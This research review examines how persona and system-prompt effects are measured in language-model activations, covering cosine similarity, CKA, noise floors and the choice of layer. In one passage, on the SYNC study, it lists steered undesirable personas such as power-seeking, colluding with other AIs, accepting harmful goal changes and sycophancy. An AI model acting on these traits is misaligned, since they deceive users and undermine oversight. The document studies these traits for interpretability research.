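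Godey and colleagues suggest that attention helps cause the shared direction. When they added the same vector to all the inputs of an untrained transformer block, its attention became sharper, meaning it concentrated on fewer tokens. They also found that during BERT's training, the vectors that determine the attention weights drifted along a common line as attention became sharper. Training may therefore produce a shared direction because sharp attention is useful.

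Not all transformers are anisotropic. Machina and Mercer (2024), in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, found that the large Pythia models have activations spread evenly around the origin, and attribute this to how the models' final layer normalisation develops in training. Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, linked anisotropy to word frequency and to training updates that are unusually large along a few directions in which the activations vary. They also note that some earlier conclusions rest on unreliable measures of how evenly vectors are spread. This disagreement is a reason to measure the shared component in the model and layer used for a persona study instead of assuming a value.

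### What centring changes in practice

In Mistral-7B, a newer model, the shared component was large across Robbani's 169 demographic groups. The mean of their residual-stream activations was 0.950 times as long as a typical single activation. This ratio would be close to 0 if the activations pointed in random directions and 1 if they all pointed the same way.

When the ratio is 0.950, the group's typical deviation is 31% of the activation's length, rather than 5%. The shared part and the deviation are at roughly right angles, so their squared lengths add up to the activation's squared length, and the deviation's share of the length is √(1 − 0.95²). This corresponds to the middle row of the earlier table, where the predicted raw cosine between groups with unrelated deviations is about 0.90. Robbani measured a median of 0.90 at layer 17.

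Groups of the same type, such as two combinations of age and party, were even closer, with cosines of at least 0.88. Robbani still found rank correlations between the groups' cosine distances and their survey distances of 0.455 for age and party and 0.490 for education and income. Personas can therefore be arranged meaningfully even when their cosines are all high and fall within a narrow range.

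Centring raised the correlation when Robbani pooled all the types but lowered it within each type checked:

| Pairs compared at layer 17 | Raw | Centred |
|---|---|---|
| All types together | 0.185 | 0.301 |
| Age and party | 0.455 | 0.375 |
| Education and income | 0.490 | 0.454 |
| Race and religion | 0.072 | 0.033 |

The pooled gain appeared at all 32 layers, ranging from 0.07 to 0.16, so checking more layers would not have exposed the problem.

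One possible reason for the drop within types is that the subtracted mean covers all six types. The mean of the age-and-party groups differs from this overall mean, so these groups still share a component after centring, though a different one from before. Centring has moved the origin from which the cosine measures angles, but not to the middle of these groups. Moving the origin doesn't change Euclidean distances, so repeating an analysis with them is a simple way to check whether a result depends on the choice of origin.

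In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) study how a word's average activation changes from layer to layer. They centre the activations before computing any measure because of anisotropy and rogue dimensions. Their main results include the rogue dimensions, but a separate analysis shows that leaving these out improves the method's predictions.

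### When the average cosine is close to zero

The trait vectors of Geng and colleagues look very different from Robbani's activations. Across all pairs of traits, the average cosine was 0.003, and the mean of the vectors was only 6.8% as long as a typical vector. Each trait vector is a difference between two opposite poles, which cancels anything common to both, so the model's activations may still have a shared component.

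Centring these vectors again made almost no difference. The correlation with human ratings was 0.7647 before and 0.7645 after.

The average cosine can also be close to zero when the traits are related, because the choice of which pole to subtract from which is arbitrary. If the vector for warm minus cold has a cosine of 0.8 with the vector for friendly minus unfriendly, reversing the second subtraction changes the cosine to −0.8. Positive and negative values can therefore cancel out when averaged over many pairs of traits.

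The trait vectors in the study had an average cosine of 0.003, but other results indicate that large positive and negative cosines cancelled out in that average. The first principal component explained 36.6% of the variance among the vectors, and their effective dimension was only 5.16. For vectors of roughly equal length centred near zero, the average squared cosine is about one divided by the effective dimension, so a typical cosine here was about 0.44 in size, positive or negative.

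Geng and colleagues also measured how consistent a trait vector is by computing separate vectors for the same trait from different pairs of characters, with each pair containing one character from each pole. Two vectors for the same trait had a median similarity of 0.595, compared with 0.003 for vectors of different traits. A similarity of 0.6 between two trait vectors in this study is therefore about what a researcher would get by measuring the same trait twice. The same value between two of Robbani's raw activations would indicate an unusually large difference, since no pair at layer 17 had a cosine below 0.73.

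### Why small changes barely lower CKA

CKA ignores a constant offset. It is also insensitive to small changes in the arrangement of the questions, because it is the cosine of the angle between two tables of dot products. A small change in the activations creates a small angle θ between the tables, roughly proportional to the size of the change. The cosine of a small angle is about 1 − θ²/2, so halving the change reduces the difference between CKA and 1 to about a quarter of its size.

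Usama and Chang derive this from the CKA formula. Let X be the centred activations without a persona and Y = X + E the centred activations with one. Let A = XᵀX and C = EᵀX, and write ⟨A, C⟩ for the sum of the products of their matching entries. Keeping only terms up to the first power of E,

numerator of CKA ≈ ‖A‖² + 2⟨A, C⟩

denominator of CKA ≈ ‖A‖² + ⟨A, C⟩ + ⟨A, Cᵀ⟩.

Because A is symmetric, ⟨A, Cᵀ⟩ equals ⟨A, C⟩. The numerator and the denominator are then the same, and their ratio is 1. CKA falls below 1 only because of terms that contain E at least twice. Usama and Chang limit the size of the drop as follows:

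1 − CKA ≤ 2‖E‖² / ‖XᵀX‖ + terms in the third power of E.

If e is ‖E‖ / ‖X‖, the size of the change relative to the spread of the activations, and D is the effective dimension of X, then the main term of the bound is 2e²√D. When D is 20, a change of 5% can lower CKA by at most about 0.02, and a change of 10% by at most about 0.09. To lower CKA below 0.95, a persona has to change the arrangement by at least about 7.5%, and it may take much more because the bound describes the worst case.

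The rectangle of four questions from the earlier example shows the same pattern. CKA is 0.9988 when a persona stretches the rectangle's short side by 10%, and 0.9949 when the stretch is 20%. Doubling the stretch makes the gap from 1 about four times as large, 0.0051 instead of 0.0012.

The bound guarantees that a small change gives a high CKA, but a large change can give one too, since a rotation of any size leaves the score at 1. Usama and Chang take the bound as support for using CKA as a proxy for the size of a change, but their measurements are better evidence for this. Within each of 14 models, system prompts that produced a larger E at the middle layer also tended to push CKA below 0.95 in more layers, with rank correlations from 0.71 to 0.95. So the prompts they tested didn't mainly produce changes that CKA ignores, leaving aside constant offsets, which their E ignores too.

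### Why no universal threshold exists

The meaning of a similarity value depends on the model, the layer, how the researcher summarises and centres the activations and, for CKA, the effective dimension, so a fixed cutoff such as 0.95 does not suit every comparison.

A threshold also has to be based on the right comparison. Usama and Chang justify 0.95 with a split-half test, which compares activations under identical prompts and gave an average CKA of 0.997 with a standard deviation of 0.003. That puts 0.95 about 16 standard deviations below the average, not the roughly 300 reported in the paper, though 0.95 is still far outside the range of chance. But the test only measures how much CKA varies when the prompt stays the same, not how much it would fall if the researchers reworded the prompt without changing the persona.

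The cutoff also changed the percentage of layers that counted as affected by the system prompts. In OLMo-2-7B, the most affected model, it was 55% with a cutoff of 0.90 and 82% with a cutoff of 0.99. The ranking of the models stayed almost the same, so it is more reliable than any single percentage.

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) shows how to set a cutoff from data. The researchers looked for layers whose output points against the previous layer's, and counted any cosine below −0.1 as a case. To see how often this would happen by chance, they compared the outputs of neighbouring layers on different tokens. Those cosines had a mean of −0.004 and a standard deviation of 0.033, so −0.1 is about three standard deviations below the mean. For random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation would be only 0.016, and the same cutoff would be about six standard deviations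 out. The measured spread was wider because the layer outputs varied mostly within 500 to 800 dimensions, which makes large cosines more likely by chance. The cutoff suits those outputs in that model, so another study would have to measure its own.

### Measuring a noise floor

For a persona comparison, the most useful reference is the noise floor that paraphrases provide. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) notes that cosine similarity is sensitive to minor changes in the formatting of the input, so the floor can be well below 1 even when the meaning is the same. A researcher can measure it and use it as follows:

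1. Write several wordings of each persona, and of the neutral prompt, that vary the phrasing, punctuation and layout.
2. Run the same questions under every wording, and record activations at the same token, layer and place.
3. Compute 1 − similarity between wordings of the same persona. The average is the noise floor, expressed as a gap from 1.
4. Compute 1 − similarity between wordings of different personas.
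5. Report both numbers, along with what the centring subtracted and over which set of activations.

Suppose the average cosine similarity is 0.995 between two wordings of the same prompt, whether professor or teacher, and 0.985 between a professor wording and a teacher wording. The gap from 1 is 0.005 for rewording alone, which is the noise floor, and 0.015 between the personas, which is three times as large.

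If the vectors have equal length, the researcher can also subtract the noise floor, which measures the scatter due to wording. This works because the average squared distance between wordings of two personas equals the squared distance between the personas' averages plus that scatter. In the example, subtracting 0.005 from 0.015 leaves 0.010, which corresponds to a displacement of 14%, compared with 17% from the raw cosine of 0.985.

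Vasilenko's agents differed by about three times the noise floor on this measure, or 2.6 times once the documents had the same format. Matching the formats raised the raw cosine between agents only from 0.978 to 0.982, which makes the correction look negligible.

The noise floor can differ between personas in the same study. The standard deviation of Robbani's fidelity scores across the four templates was 0.02 to 0.05 for groups defined by age and party or by education and income, but 0.12 to 0.13 for groups defined partly by race. A noise floor measured on the first two types of group would make differences between personas that include race look more reliable than they are.

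Every reported gap also needs an interval, which the researcher can get by bootstrapping: repeatedly resampling the data with replacement and recomputing the result. The samples should vary both the questions and the wordings. Resampling only the questions shows how much the result depends on them, but even 1,000 questions under one wording can't show how the result would change under another. Usama and Chang report narrow bootstrap intervals for their share of affected layers, 0.019 wide on average, but each of their personas has a single wording.

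Resampling should treat wordings and personas as whole units, because results that share a prompt aren't independent. For example, one of Robbani's patching experiments used 12 pairs of demographic groups with 20 questions each. A test that treated all 240 results as independent gave a p-value of 0.0027. A test on the 12 pairs gave 0.019, which was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests. In a persona study with three wordings per persona, the interval will often be wide however many questions the researcher adds, so the researcher should add wordings to narrow it.

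## How similarity changes from layer to layer

Computing the same similarity at every layer gives a depth profile, a curve that shows where in the network two conditions differ most. Published depth profiles for personas vary. In some, personas become steadily less similar with depth. In others, they are least similar in the middle of the network. In still others, they differ in a band of layers whose position depends on the model.

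### Twenty system prompts in 17 models

Usama and Chang compared the most models and prompts. Their 17 models come from eight families and have 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters (learned weights). At every layer, they computed linear CKA between the activations with and without each of the 20 system prompts, averaged it over the 100 questions, and counted the layer as affected if the average was below 0.95.

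The activation tables here have one row per token of a single question, whereas those in the earlier examples had one row per question. The CKA score therefore shows whether the prompt changes how the activations for a question's tokens are arranged relative to each other, for instance by moving the activation for "sky" closer to the one for "blue".

The 20 prompts fall into five categories of four. The percentages are averages over the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters.

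| Category | Example | Layers affected | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | "You are a kindergarten teacher. Explain everything simply." | 50.3% | 19.5 |
| Format | "Respond only in bullet points. Never use paragraphs." | 44.5% | 14.2 |
| Domain | "You are a physics professor at MIT." | 26.2% | 24.5 |
| Safety | "Always prioritize user safety. If unsure, err on the side of caution." | 7.3% | 9.2 |
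| Minimal | "You are a helpful assistant." | 4.9% | 9.7 |

Persona and format prompts affected significantly more layers than safety and minimal prompts did, and safety and minimal prompts did not differ significantly from each other. The gap between persona and safety prompts was also large in the biggest models. In Llama 3.1 70B, persona prompts affected 81.5% of the layers and safety prompts affected 9.1%. In Qwen 2.5 72B, the figures were 33.0% and 5.1%.

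Among the persona prompts, the Shakespearean actor affected 61.2% of layers, the Python programmer 54.5%, the grumpy old man who hates technology 47.8%, and the kindergarten teacher 36.2%. Usama and Chang suggest that prompts affect more layers when they request a style further from the model's usual one.

The models differed even more than the categories:

| Family | Layers affected, by model size |
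|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.6% (1.5B), 13.9% (3B), 17.9% (7B), 18.8% (14B), 19.4% (32B), 20.1% (72B) |
| Llama 3 | 35.7% (3B), 59.4% (8B, in Nvidia's Nemotron version), 64.2% (70B) |
| Gemma | 33.3% (Gemma 1, 2B), 46.2% (Gemma 2, 2B), 45.2% (Gemma 2, 9B) |
| Others | 4.2% (SmolLM2), 31.2% (InternLM 2.5), 37.5% (Phi-3.5), 50.0% (Mistral 7B), 68.8% (OLMo 2) |

In 14 of the 17 models, the effect reached well beyond the first and last few layers. The affected layers formed continuous bands, so the effect was not uniform across the network. The steepest fall in CKA came within the first 6% of the network in Mistral and InternLM, but within the last 6% in Phi-3.5, Gemma 2, OLMo 2 and all the Qwen models except the largest. Usama and Chang conclude that prompts change particular layers, which vary with the model and the kind of instruction.

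### What the percentages leave open

For the smaller models, the percentages in the second table correspond to whole numbers of layers, such as 1 of 28 in the smallest Qwen and 22 of 32 in OLMo. This suggests that Usama and Chang averaged CKA over all 20 prompts before applying the 0.95 cutoff, although they also describe averaging the percentages for separate prompts. The two methods give different results. The 14 smaller models average 33.3%, while the five category figures average 26.6%. These averages would be equal if both came from averaging the same percentages. A few prompts with very low CKA can pull a layer's average below the cutoff, so OLMo's 68.8% may overstate the effect of a typical prompt.

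The physics professor from the running example counts as a domain prompt and the kindergarten teacher as a persona prompt. The four domain prompts only assign a profession, but three of the four persona prompts also include an instruction about the reply, such as "Respond in iambic pentameter". The high figure for personas may therefore partly reflect style instructions, which would fit the similar figure for format prompts. Style instructions can't be the whole explanation, because the grumpy old man prompt has none and still affected almost half the layers.

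More fundamentally, Usama and Chang do not state how they matched tokens between the two inputs. CKA needs the same number of rows in both tables, but adding a system prompt makes one input longer. If they used only the question's tokens, each row compares the same token in both inputs. If they kept the same number of tokens from the start of each input, some rows would compare a system prompt token with a question token, and CKA would fall simply because the texts differ.

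Their check on prompt length doesn't settle this. They correlated average token count with the share of affected layers and got 0.40 (p = 0.505). That p-value corresponds to five data points, one per category, which is too few to rule out even a strong effect of length. The safety prompts were slightly longer than the persona prompts, averaging 15.0 tokens against 13.8, so length alone would predict a larger effect for safety, which is some evidence against length as the explanation.

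The models' different conversation formats also complicate comparisons between them, as Usama and Chang acknowledge. Qwen 2.5's standard format, for example, inserts a default system message when the user supplies none, so a run with "no system prompt" may contain one in some models and not in others.

A cutoff of 0.95 isn't equally strict at every layer, even within one model. By the bound on CKA, a 10% change can lower the score by at most about 0.04 in a layer with an effective dimension of 4 and about 0.20 in a layer with an effective dimension of 100. A band of layers could therefore look affected just because their activations vary along more directions, even if the prompt's relative effect were the same at every layer. The study also didn't use paraphrases to measure a noise floor.

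### When a probe succeeds and CKA stays near one

Usama and Chang also fitted a linear probe at every layer to identify the prompt's category. Each probe's input was the difference between the activations with and without the prompt, for 19 prompts and 100 questions. Across the 14 smaller models, the probes averaged 97.8% accuracy and were at least 85% accurate at every layer, compared with 21% for guessing.

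They interpret the combination of high probe accuracy and high CKA as "encoding without restructuring", meaning that the model encodes a safety instruction at every layer but changes its processing very little in response. This might help explain why safety instructions in system prompts sometimes fail.

A constant offset would also produce high CKA and a successful probe, because CKA ignores the offset while a probe fitted on the differences between activations can detect it perfectly. The offset could be large and change the model's output. Researchers often steer a model by adding the same vector to every token's activations, which leaves CKA at 1 in the layer where they add it. High CKA and a successful probe are therefore consistent with either a small effect or a large uniform one.

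This matters particularly for the safety prompts, whose shallow effect Usama and Chang explain by citing earlier research in which a single direction controlled whether a model refuses. CKA misses a shift along one direction if the shift is about the same for all tokens. The length of the average difference vector, relative to the spread of the activations, would show whether the safety prompts really had a small effect.

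The choice of questions makes a small effect likely in any case. The 100 questions covered factual recall, reasoning, creative writing and following instructions. A Shakespearean persona changes the answer to almost any of them, but a safety instruction rarely calls for a different answer. The 7.3% therefore reflects the effect of safety prompts on questions where they mostly don't apply, and is weak evidence about their effect when a user makes a request they cover.

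The probe could succeed by recognising the 19 individual prompts, because each category contains only three or four fixed texts and ordinary cross-validation over the 1,900 examples puts every text in both the training and the test data. To show that the model represents "persona" or "safety" as a category, a researcher would have to test the probe on prompts it had not been fitted on.

### Matching profiles and opposite instructions

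One of the four prompts in the safety category removes restrictions instead of imposing them. Usama and Chang compared its depth profile with the average profile of the other three. They found a mean correlation of 0.997 across the smaller models, and 0.998 in both Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. They conclude that restrictive and permissive instructions engage "near-identical computational pathways".

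The correlation shows only that CKA rises and falls at the same layers. Suppose the gap between CKA and 1 at four successive layers is 0.001, 0.002, 0.004 and 0.010 under one prompt, and 0.010, 0.020, 0.040 and 0.100 under another. The correlation is exactly 1, although the second prompt's gaps are ten times as large.

CKA also doesn't show the direction of a prompt's effect. The gap between CKA and 1 depends mainly on the square of the change in the activations, so two prompts that push the activations a small amount in opposite directions get nearly the same score. A restrictive and a permissive instruction could have opposite effects at every layer and still have matching profiles. The cosine between their difference vectors would test this, because it would be near 1 if the two prompts shift the activations in the same direction and near −1 if they shift them in opposite directions. It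 would also help to know how well the safety profile correlates with those of unrelated prompts. Many prompts might produce a similar curve in a given model simply because its layers differ in effective dimension.

### From affected layers to the output

To find out whether the affected layers influence what a model writes, Usama and Chang used activation patching on ten programming questions. They ran each question under a system prompt, replaced the activations at the five lowest-CKA layers with those from the run without the system prompt, and measured the change in the share of output lines that looked like code. Then they did the same for the five highest-CKA layers. In 16 of the 17 models, patching the low-CKA layers had a larger effect, by more than the required margin of 0.01. In the three largest models, the change was above 0.42 for the low-CKA layers and below 0.03 for the high-CKA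 layers.

The result supports the view that the prompt influences the output through these layers, but the comparison favours that view in two ways. Low CKA tends to go with a larger change in the activations, so patching these layers alters the activations more. The layers' position may also matter. Xu's experiments suggest that after a patch in an early layer, later blocks can attend to the system prompt again and restore the missing information, whereas a patch near the end leaves few blocks to do so. A fairer control would patch layers at a similar depth, or make a random change of the same size. The outcome measure, the amount of code in a reply, is also too narrow to show much about a persona's tone or the effect of a safety instruction.

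SmolLM2, the only model that failed the test, has just one affected layer, which the paper defines as a layer with similarity below 0.95. The smallest Qwen model passed but also has just one, so four of its five "most affected" layers don't meet that definition.

Usama and Chang then compared the share of affected layers with how much each model's replies varied. They measured variation as 1 minus the average ROUGE-L overlap between replies under different prompts. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share. OLMo 2's replies varied the most, at 0.683, and SmolLM2's varied much less, at 0.493. The rank correlation across the 17 models was 0.761, and it fell to 0.645 without the format prompts, which change the wording almost mechanically.

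Models with more affected layers tend to write more varied replies. Because each data point in this analysis is a model, the correlation doesn't show that a prompt that affects more layers within one model changes the reply more. Six of the 17 models are from the Qwen family, and models from the same family may resemble one another for many reasons.

Some of the reported p-values don't match the stated number of models. For the 14 smaller models, Usama and Chang give a correlation of 0.745 with a p-value of 0.009, but that p-value would be right for 11 models. With 14, it would be about 0.002. The correlation would be significant either way, but it's unclear which models the analysis included.

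### Cosine similarity after personality training

In *Personality Vector*, Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) compared models instead of prompts and found a simpler pattern across layers. They fine-tuned ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each on 10,000 dialogues that express a high or low level of one "Big Five" personality trait, such as extraversion. Their "personality vector" is the resulting change in the model's weights, not a difference between activations. They then gave the original and fine-tuned models the same text and computed the cosine similarity between their activations at every layer.

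Sun and colleagues found that the similarity between the original and fine-tuned models fell steadily with depth on questions from a personality test, with larger and more varied drops after layer 16 of 32. On school maths problems, they found no significant difference between the models. When they gave the original model a prompt describing the personality, its similarity to the fine-tuned model stayed above 0.90 at every layer. They take these results as evidence that prompting and fine-tuning produce similar internal traits, and that deeper layers hold more trait-specific information.

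Two activations of equal length with a cosine of 0.90 differ by about 45% of that length, so the match between prompting and fine-tuning may be fairly loose. Fine-tuning on any dialogues, whatever traits they express, might produce a similar steady decline, because it changes the weights in every block and each block can add to the difference it receives from the one before. The ten changes in weights had cosine similarities above 0.3 with one another, even though some were for opposite traits. Sun and colleagues attribute this partly to a conversational style that all the dialogues share. Fine-tuning a copy of the model on neutral dialogues would show how much of the decline comes from that style.

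### Features that several personas share

*Many Are My Names* (2026) also found that personas separate with depth, using a different kind of measurement based on sparse autoencoders. These are small networks trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. The directions, called features, often correspond to recognisable concepts. The paper compared the default assistant in Gemma 3 4B with four personas: Jamy, a janitor in a CD store; Jane, an English teacher; a factory robot; and Poppy, a dog.

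A feature counted as present for a character if its average activation for that character was at least half its highest average for any of the five characters. In the 34-layer model, the share of features present for all five fell from about 22% at layer 9 (24 of 108) to 9% at layer 17 (20 of 225) and 5% at layer 22 (9 of 196).

Two kinds of feature accounted for most of the separation. Features for tone, such as "childlike" for Poppy, rose from 5 at layer 9 to 48 at layer 17. Features for a subject area, such as "teacher" for Jane, rose from 2 to 24 over the same layers and then to 42 at layer 22. The researchers confirmed their main claims in Llama 3.1 8B.

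The exact counts depend on how the researchers selected the features. They had already removed features that were about equally active in all settings, so the 24 shared features at layer 9 leave out much of what the characters have in common. The number of features that came from the last token before the reply also rose with depth, from 18 at layer 9 to 83 at layer 17 and 90 at layer 22. Part of the separation might therefore reflect a shift towards this token, where the model is preparing its first word.

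### Simulated survey respondents

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Parametric Social Identity Injection and Diversification in Public Opinion Simulation* that the diversity of a model's activations across personas rises and then falls with depth. They simulated 500 respondents to the World Values Survey, an international study of people's values, by giving the model a profile of each person's age, sex, country, job, religion and other attributes. They recorded the activation at the last prompt token for a single question from the survey's section on corruption. They measured diversity at each layer as the average distance from each respondent's activation to its k-th nearest neighbour.

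Activations for different simulated respondents were similar in the lower layers, diverged in the middle layers and became more similar again in the upper layers. This pattern appeared in all four models tested, with 7 to 24 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues call the final convergence "Diversity Collapse" and link it to a familiar problem with simulated surveys, whose answers vary much less than those of real people. In their view, social identities become harder to distinguish as the prompt's influence fades from layer to layer.

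Respondents can have close neighbours while their groups stay far apart. Suppose six respondents lie on a line at 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. The distance from each to its nearest neighbour is 2. If they move to 0, 0.1, 0.2, 10, 10.1 and 10.2, that distance falls to 0.1, although they now form two clearly separate groups. Wang and colleagues describe the upper layers as containing "dense clusters", which might correspond to social groups, answers or something else. A linear probe for each attribute at every layer would show whether the identities become less separable.

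Language is one possible source of clusters, because the prompts in this analysis were in five languages, chosen at random for each respondent. The answer format is another possible source, because the model had to reply with a number, and by the upper layers the activation at the last token largely reflects which number comes next. Respondents who choose the same number would then have similar activations at that token, even if the model still represents their identities at other tokens.

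Wang and colleagues also tested a remedy that adds random noise and vectors for demographic attributes and language to the activations. It kept the simulated respondents spread out in the upper layers and brought their answers closer to the real survey. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the KL divergence between simulated and real answers was 1.22 with persona prompts alone, 0.72 with the vectors added, and 0.48 with both the vectors and the noise, so the vectors evidently contributed much of the improvement. The noise spreads the activations out by design, so the wider spread isn't evidence that the model represents identities better.

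### How the same activations give different profiles

Vasilenko's comparison of agent documents in Llama 3.1 8B shows how much the change in similarity from layer to layer can depend on the reference used for comparison. The table gives cosine distances between activations averaged over whole documents.

| Layer | Paraphrases of one agent | Different agents | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0106 | 0.0260 | 2.5 |
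| 16 | 0.0121 | 0.0329 | 2.7 |
| 24 | 0.0070 | 0.0221 | 3.2 |

The distance between agents is largest at layer 16 and smallest at layer 24. But paraphrases are also closest together at layer 24, so relative to this noise floor the agents are most distinct there. The raw distances support a peak in the middle of the network, like the one Wang and colleagues found, while the distances relative to the noise floor support a steady rise with depth. Layer 16 is also the only one of the three layers where some paraphrases were further apart than some pairs of different agents.

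The choice of similarity measure can have an even larger effect. Suppose that at one layer the activations for "blue" are (10, 1) under the teacher prompt and (10, −1) under the professor prompt, and at a later layer they are (40, 2) and (40, −2). Residual stream vectors often grow longer like this as blocks add to them. Suppose the activations for all the other tokens differ between the prompts by the same amount.

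| Measure | Earlier layer | Later layer | Change with depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.980 | 0.995 | More similar |
| Euclidean distance | 2 | 4 | Less similar |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 1 | No difference at either layer |

This may explain a result that Usama and Chang report only as a check on their method. In their data, CKA had a correlation of 0.99 with Procrustes distance, but only 0.03 with cosine similarity. They expected the low value because cosine similarity doesn't measure how tokens are arranged. With a correlation this low, a cosine profile from the same runs could look nothing like the published CKA profiles. The agreement with Procrustes distance is weaker support for CKA than the 0.99 suggests, because Procrustes distance usually ignores constant offsets and rotations too.

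The choice of token probably contributes to the rise and fall in Wang and colleagues' profile. They used the activation at the last prompt token, which reflects the model's next word much more than Vasilenko's average over a whole document does. Sun and colleagues do not state which tokens they used, so their profile is hard to compare with the other two.

Some of the profiles may describe different parts of the same curve. The deepest layer measured in *Many Are My Names* is about 65% of the way through the network, so the study could not have detected personas becoming more similar near the end. Its results are compatible with those of Wang and colleagues if personas separate up to that point and converge later. They also fit the finding by Cintas and colleagues that personas diverge most in the final third of the layers, so they can't be used to distinguish between the two.

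Differences between models also matter, since CKA falls early in Mistral and late in OLMo. But they can't explain all the disagreement, because Sun and colleagues, Vasilenko, and Wang and colleagues all tested Llama 3.1 8B. A researcher could compare the explanations on that model by running one set of personas with paraphrases, recording activations both at the last prompt token and averaged over the question's tokens, and computing every measure at every layer. If the contraction in the upper layers comes from the model preparing its answer, it should be strong at the last token and weak or absent in the average.

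## How researchers choose the layer to report

A depth profile has a value for every layer, but most studies base their main results on a single layer. According to *DISCO* (2025), a paper on steering, researchers usually steer either at one "best" layer, chosen by whatever metric interests them, or at all layers. The choice of metric matters because two metrics can select layers at opposite ends of the same network.

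### Greatest separation between personas

Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, looked for the layer where a persona stands out most. They used statements that a language model had written for 14 personas, covering personality traits, ethical theories and political views. Each persona had 300 statements it would agree with and 300 it would not. For an extravert, "I am quiet and don't socialize much" belongs to the second group. The procedure had three steps:

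1. They ran every statement through the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Granite 7B and Mistral 7B, which all have 32 layers, and saved the activation at the last token.
2. At each layer, they took 100 statements from each group and reduced the activations to their main principal components.
3. They scored how well the two groups separated, and repeated this for five random samples.

The researchers used four scores. Euclidean distance is the distance between the centres of the two groups. The other three also account for the spread within each group. The silhouette score compares each activation's distance to its own group with its distance to the other group. The Calinski–Harabasz score divides the spread between groups by the spread within them. The Davies–Bouldin score divides the spread within groups by the distance between them, so lower is better.

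The Euclidean distances were largest in layers 20 to 31, and Cintas and colleagues concluded that personas differ strongly only in the final third of the network. Their scores for agreeableness show how far this depends on the measure:

| Score | Llama 3, layer 1 → 31 | Mistral, layer 1 → 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 0.40 → 27.57 | 0.11 → 5.40 |
| Silhouette | 0.50 → 0.79 | 0.37 → 0.25 |
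| Calinski–Harabasz | 341 → 3,265 | 177 → 164 |
| Davies–Bouldin (lower is better) | 0.73 → 0.33 | 0.69 → 1.74 |

All four scores favour the last layer in Llama, but only the Euclidean distance does in Mistral. Mistral's silhouette and Davies–Bouldin scores were worse at layer 31 than at layer 1 for all 14 personas. The scores can disagree because residual stream vectors often grow longer with depth. For example, if the distance between the centres of two groups grows from 2 to 10 while the typical spread within each group grows from 1 to 8, the distance is five times as large but has fallen from 2 to 1.25 times the spread.

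Raw distance is also sensitive to extreme values. At layer 31 of Granite, the distance was about 16 to 19 for nine personas and between 2,000 and 28,000 for the other five. A gap that large more likely comes from a few extreme values, such as those in rogue dimensions, than from the personas themselves. Cintas and colleagues acknowledge that some metrics favour earlier layers for some personas, and recommend checking several metrics.

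The models in this experiment also read the statements without a persona prompt, and the two groups of statements were worded differently. The result so far shows the layer where a model distinguishes an agreeable opinion from a disagreeable one, which may not be the layer where a system prompt most changes the activations for a fixed question.

### Strongest steering effect

Researchers can also add a persona vector at one layer at a time and choose the layer where the replies change most. Chen, Arditi and colleagues did this in their 2025 paper on persona vectors and, according to Geng and colleagues, chose layer 20 for Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct. Izawa and colleagues later found that the persona vector changes direction sharply at layer 20 in the same model.

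In *SYNC*, Wicaksana, Qorib and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of search for seven undesirable personas in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They steered at a single layer, choosing the one that most accurately separated replies that showed the persona from replies that didn't on validation examples. They did this with both the usual difference between mean activations and a vector trained to make replies with the persona more probable.

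| Persona | Llama, mean difference | Llama, trained | Mistral, mean difference | Mistral, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 12 | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| Wealth-seeking | 0 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Accepting harmful changes to its goals | 4 | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Colluding with other AIs | 5 | 31 | 1 | 1 |
| Evil | 11 | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| Hallucinating | 14 | 10 | 11 | 2 |
| Sycophantic | 12 | 12 | 13 | 13 |

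The two kinds of vector led to the same layer in only 6 of 14 cases, and for collusion in Llama the layers were 26 apart. Some of the agreement is artificial, because Wicaksana and colleagues did not let two personas share a layer. Three of the first four personas in Mistral peaked at layer 0, so this rule moved two of them to layers 1 and 2. The "best steering layer" therefore depends on the particular vector as well as the model and persona.

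How researchers measure the effect of an added vector also influences which layer they report. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) measures the change in the probability of one target word and finds that this effect grows with depth. The effect depends on how the vector lines up with the matrix that converts the final residual stream into scores for the next token. A measure based on the next word will tend to favour late layers, because few blocks remain to alter the vector, while a judge's rating of a whole reply may favour an earlier layer.

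### Best match to outside data

Researchers studying whether a model arranges personas as people do can pick the layer that best matches human data. Geng and colleagues repeated their comparison with the ratings of fictional characters at different layers of Qwen 2.5-7B. The correlation peaked at layer 20 whether the prompt named a trait, a character, or both.

Choosing the best layer is very unlikely to have produced the peak correlation of 0.77, because the best of 28 independent results with shuffled trait labels would typically be below 0.01. It is harder to tell whether layer 20 is really better than layer 19 or 21, because that depends on the uncertainty in the difference between neighbouring layers. The results from the three kinds of prompt aren't independent, because they share a model and a set of human ratings.

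A test on new material is more informative. Geng and colleagues took quotations from 256 characters they had not used to build the trait vectors. They averaged the layer 20 activations over each character's lines and compared each average with the trait vectors. The resulting personality profiles had a median correlation of 0.33 with the volunteers' ratings across all 385 traits. This shows that layer 20 holds information that carries over to dialogue, but not that it works better than other layers.

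As with Robbani's heads, a good match doesn't show that the layer influences what the model writes, which Geng and colleagues did not test.

### A fixed depth

Some researchers avoid a search by fixing the layer in advance, as Lu and colleagues did when they used a middle layer in each of their three models. For models of different sizes, they need relative depth, which is the layer number divided by the number of layers. Layer 20 is 71% of the way through Qwen 2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, but 63% of the way through Llama 3.1 8B and only 25% of the way through Llama 3.3 70B. A depth-matched grid compares the same fractions in every model:

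| Model | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B (28 layers) | 7 | 14 | 21 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) | 8 | 16 | 24 | 32 |
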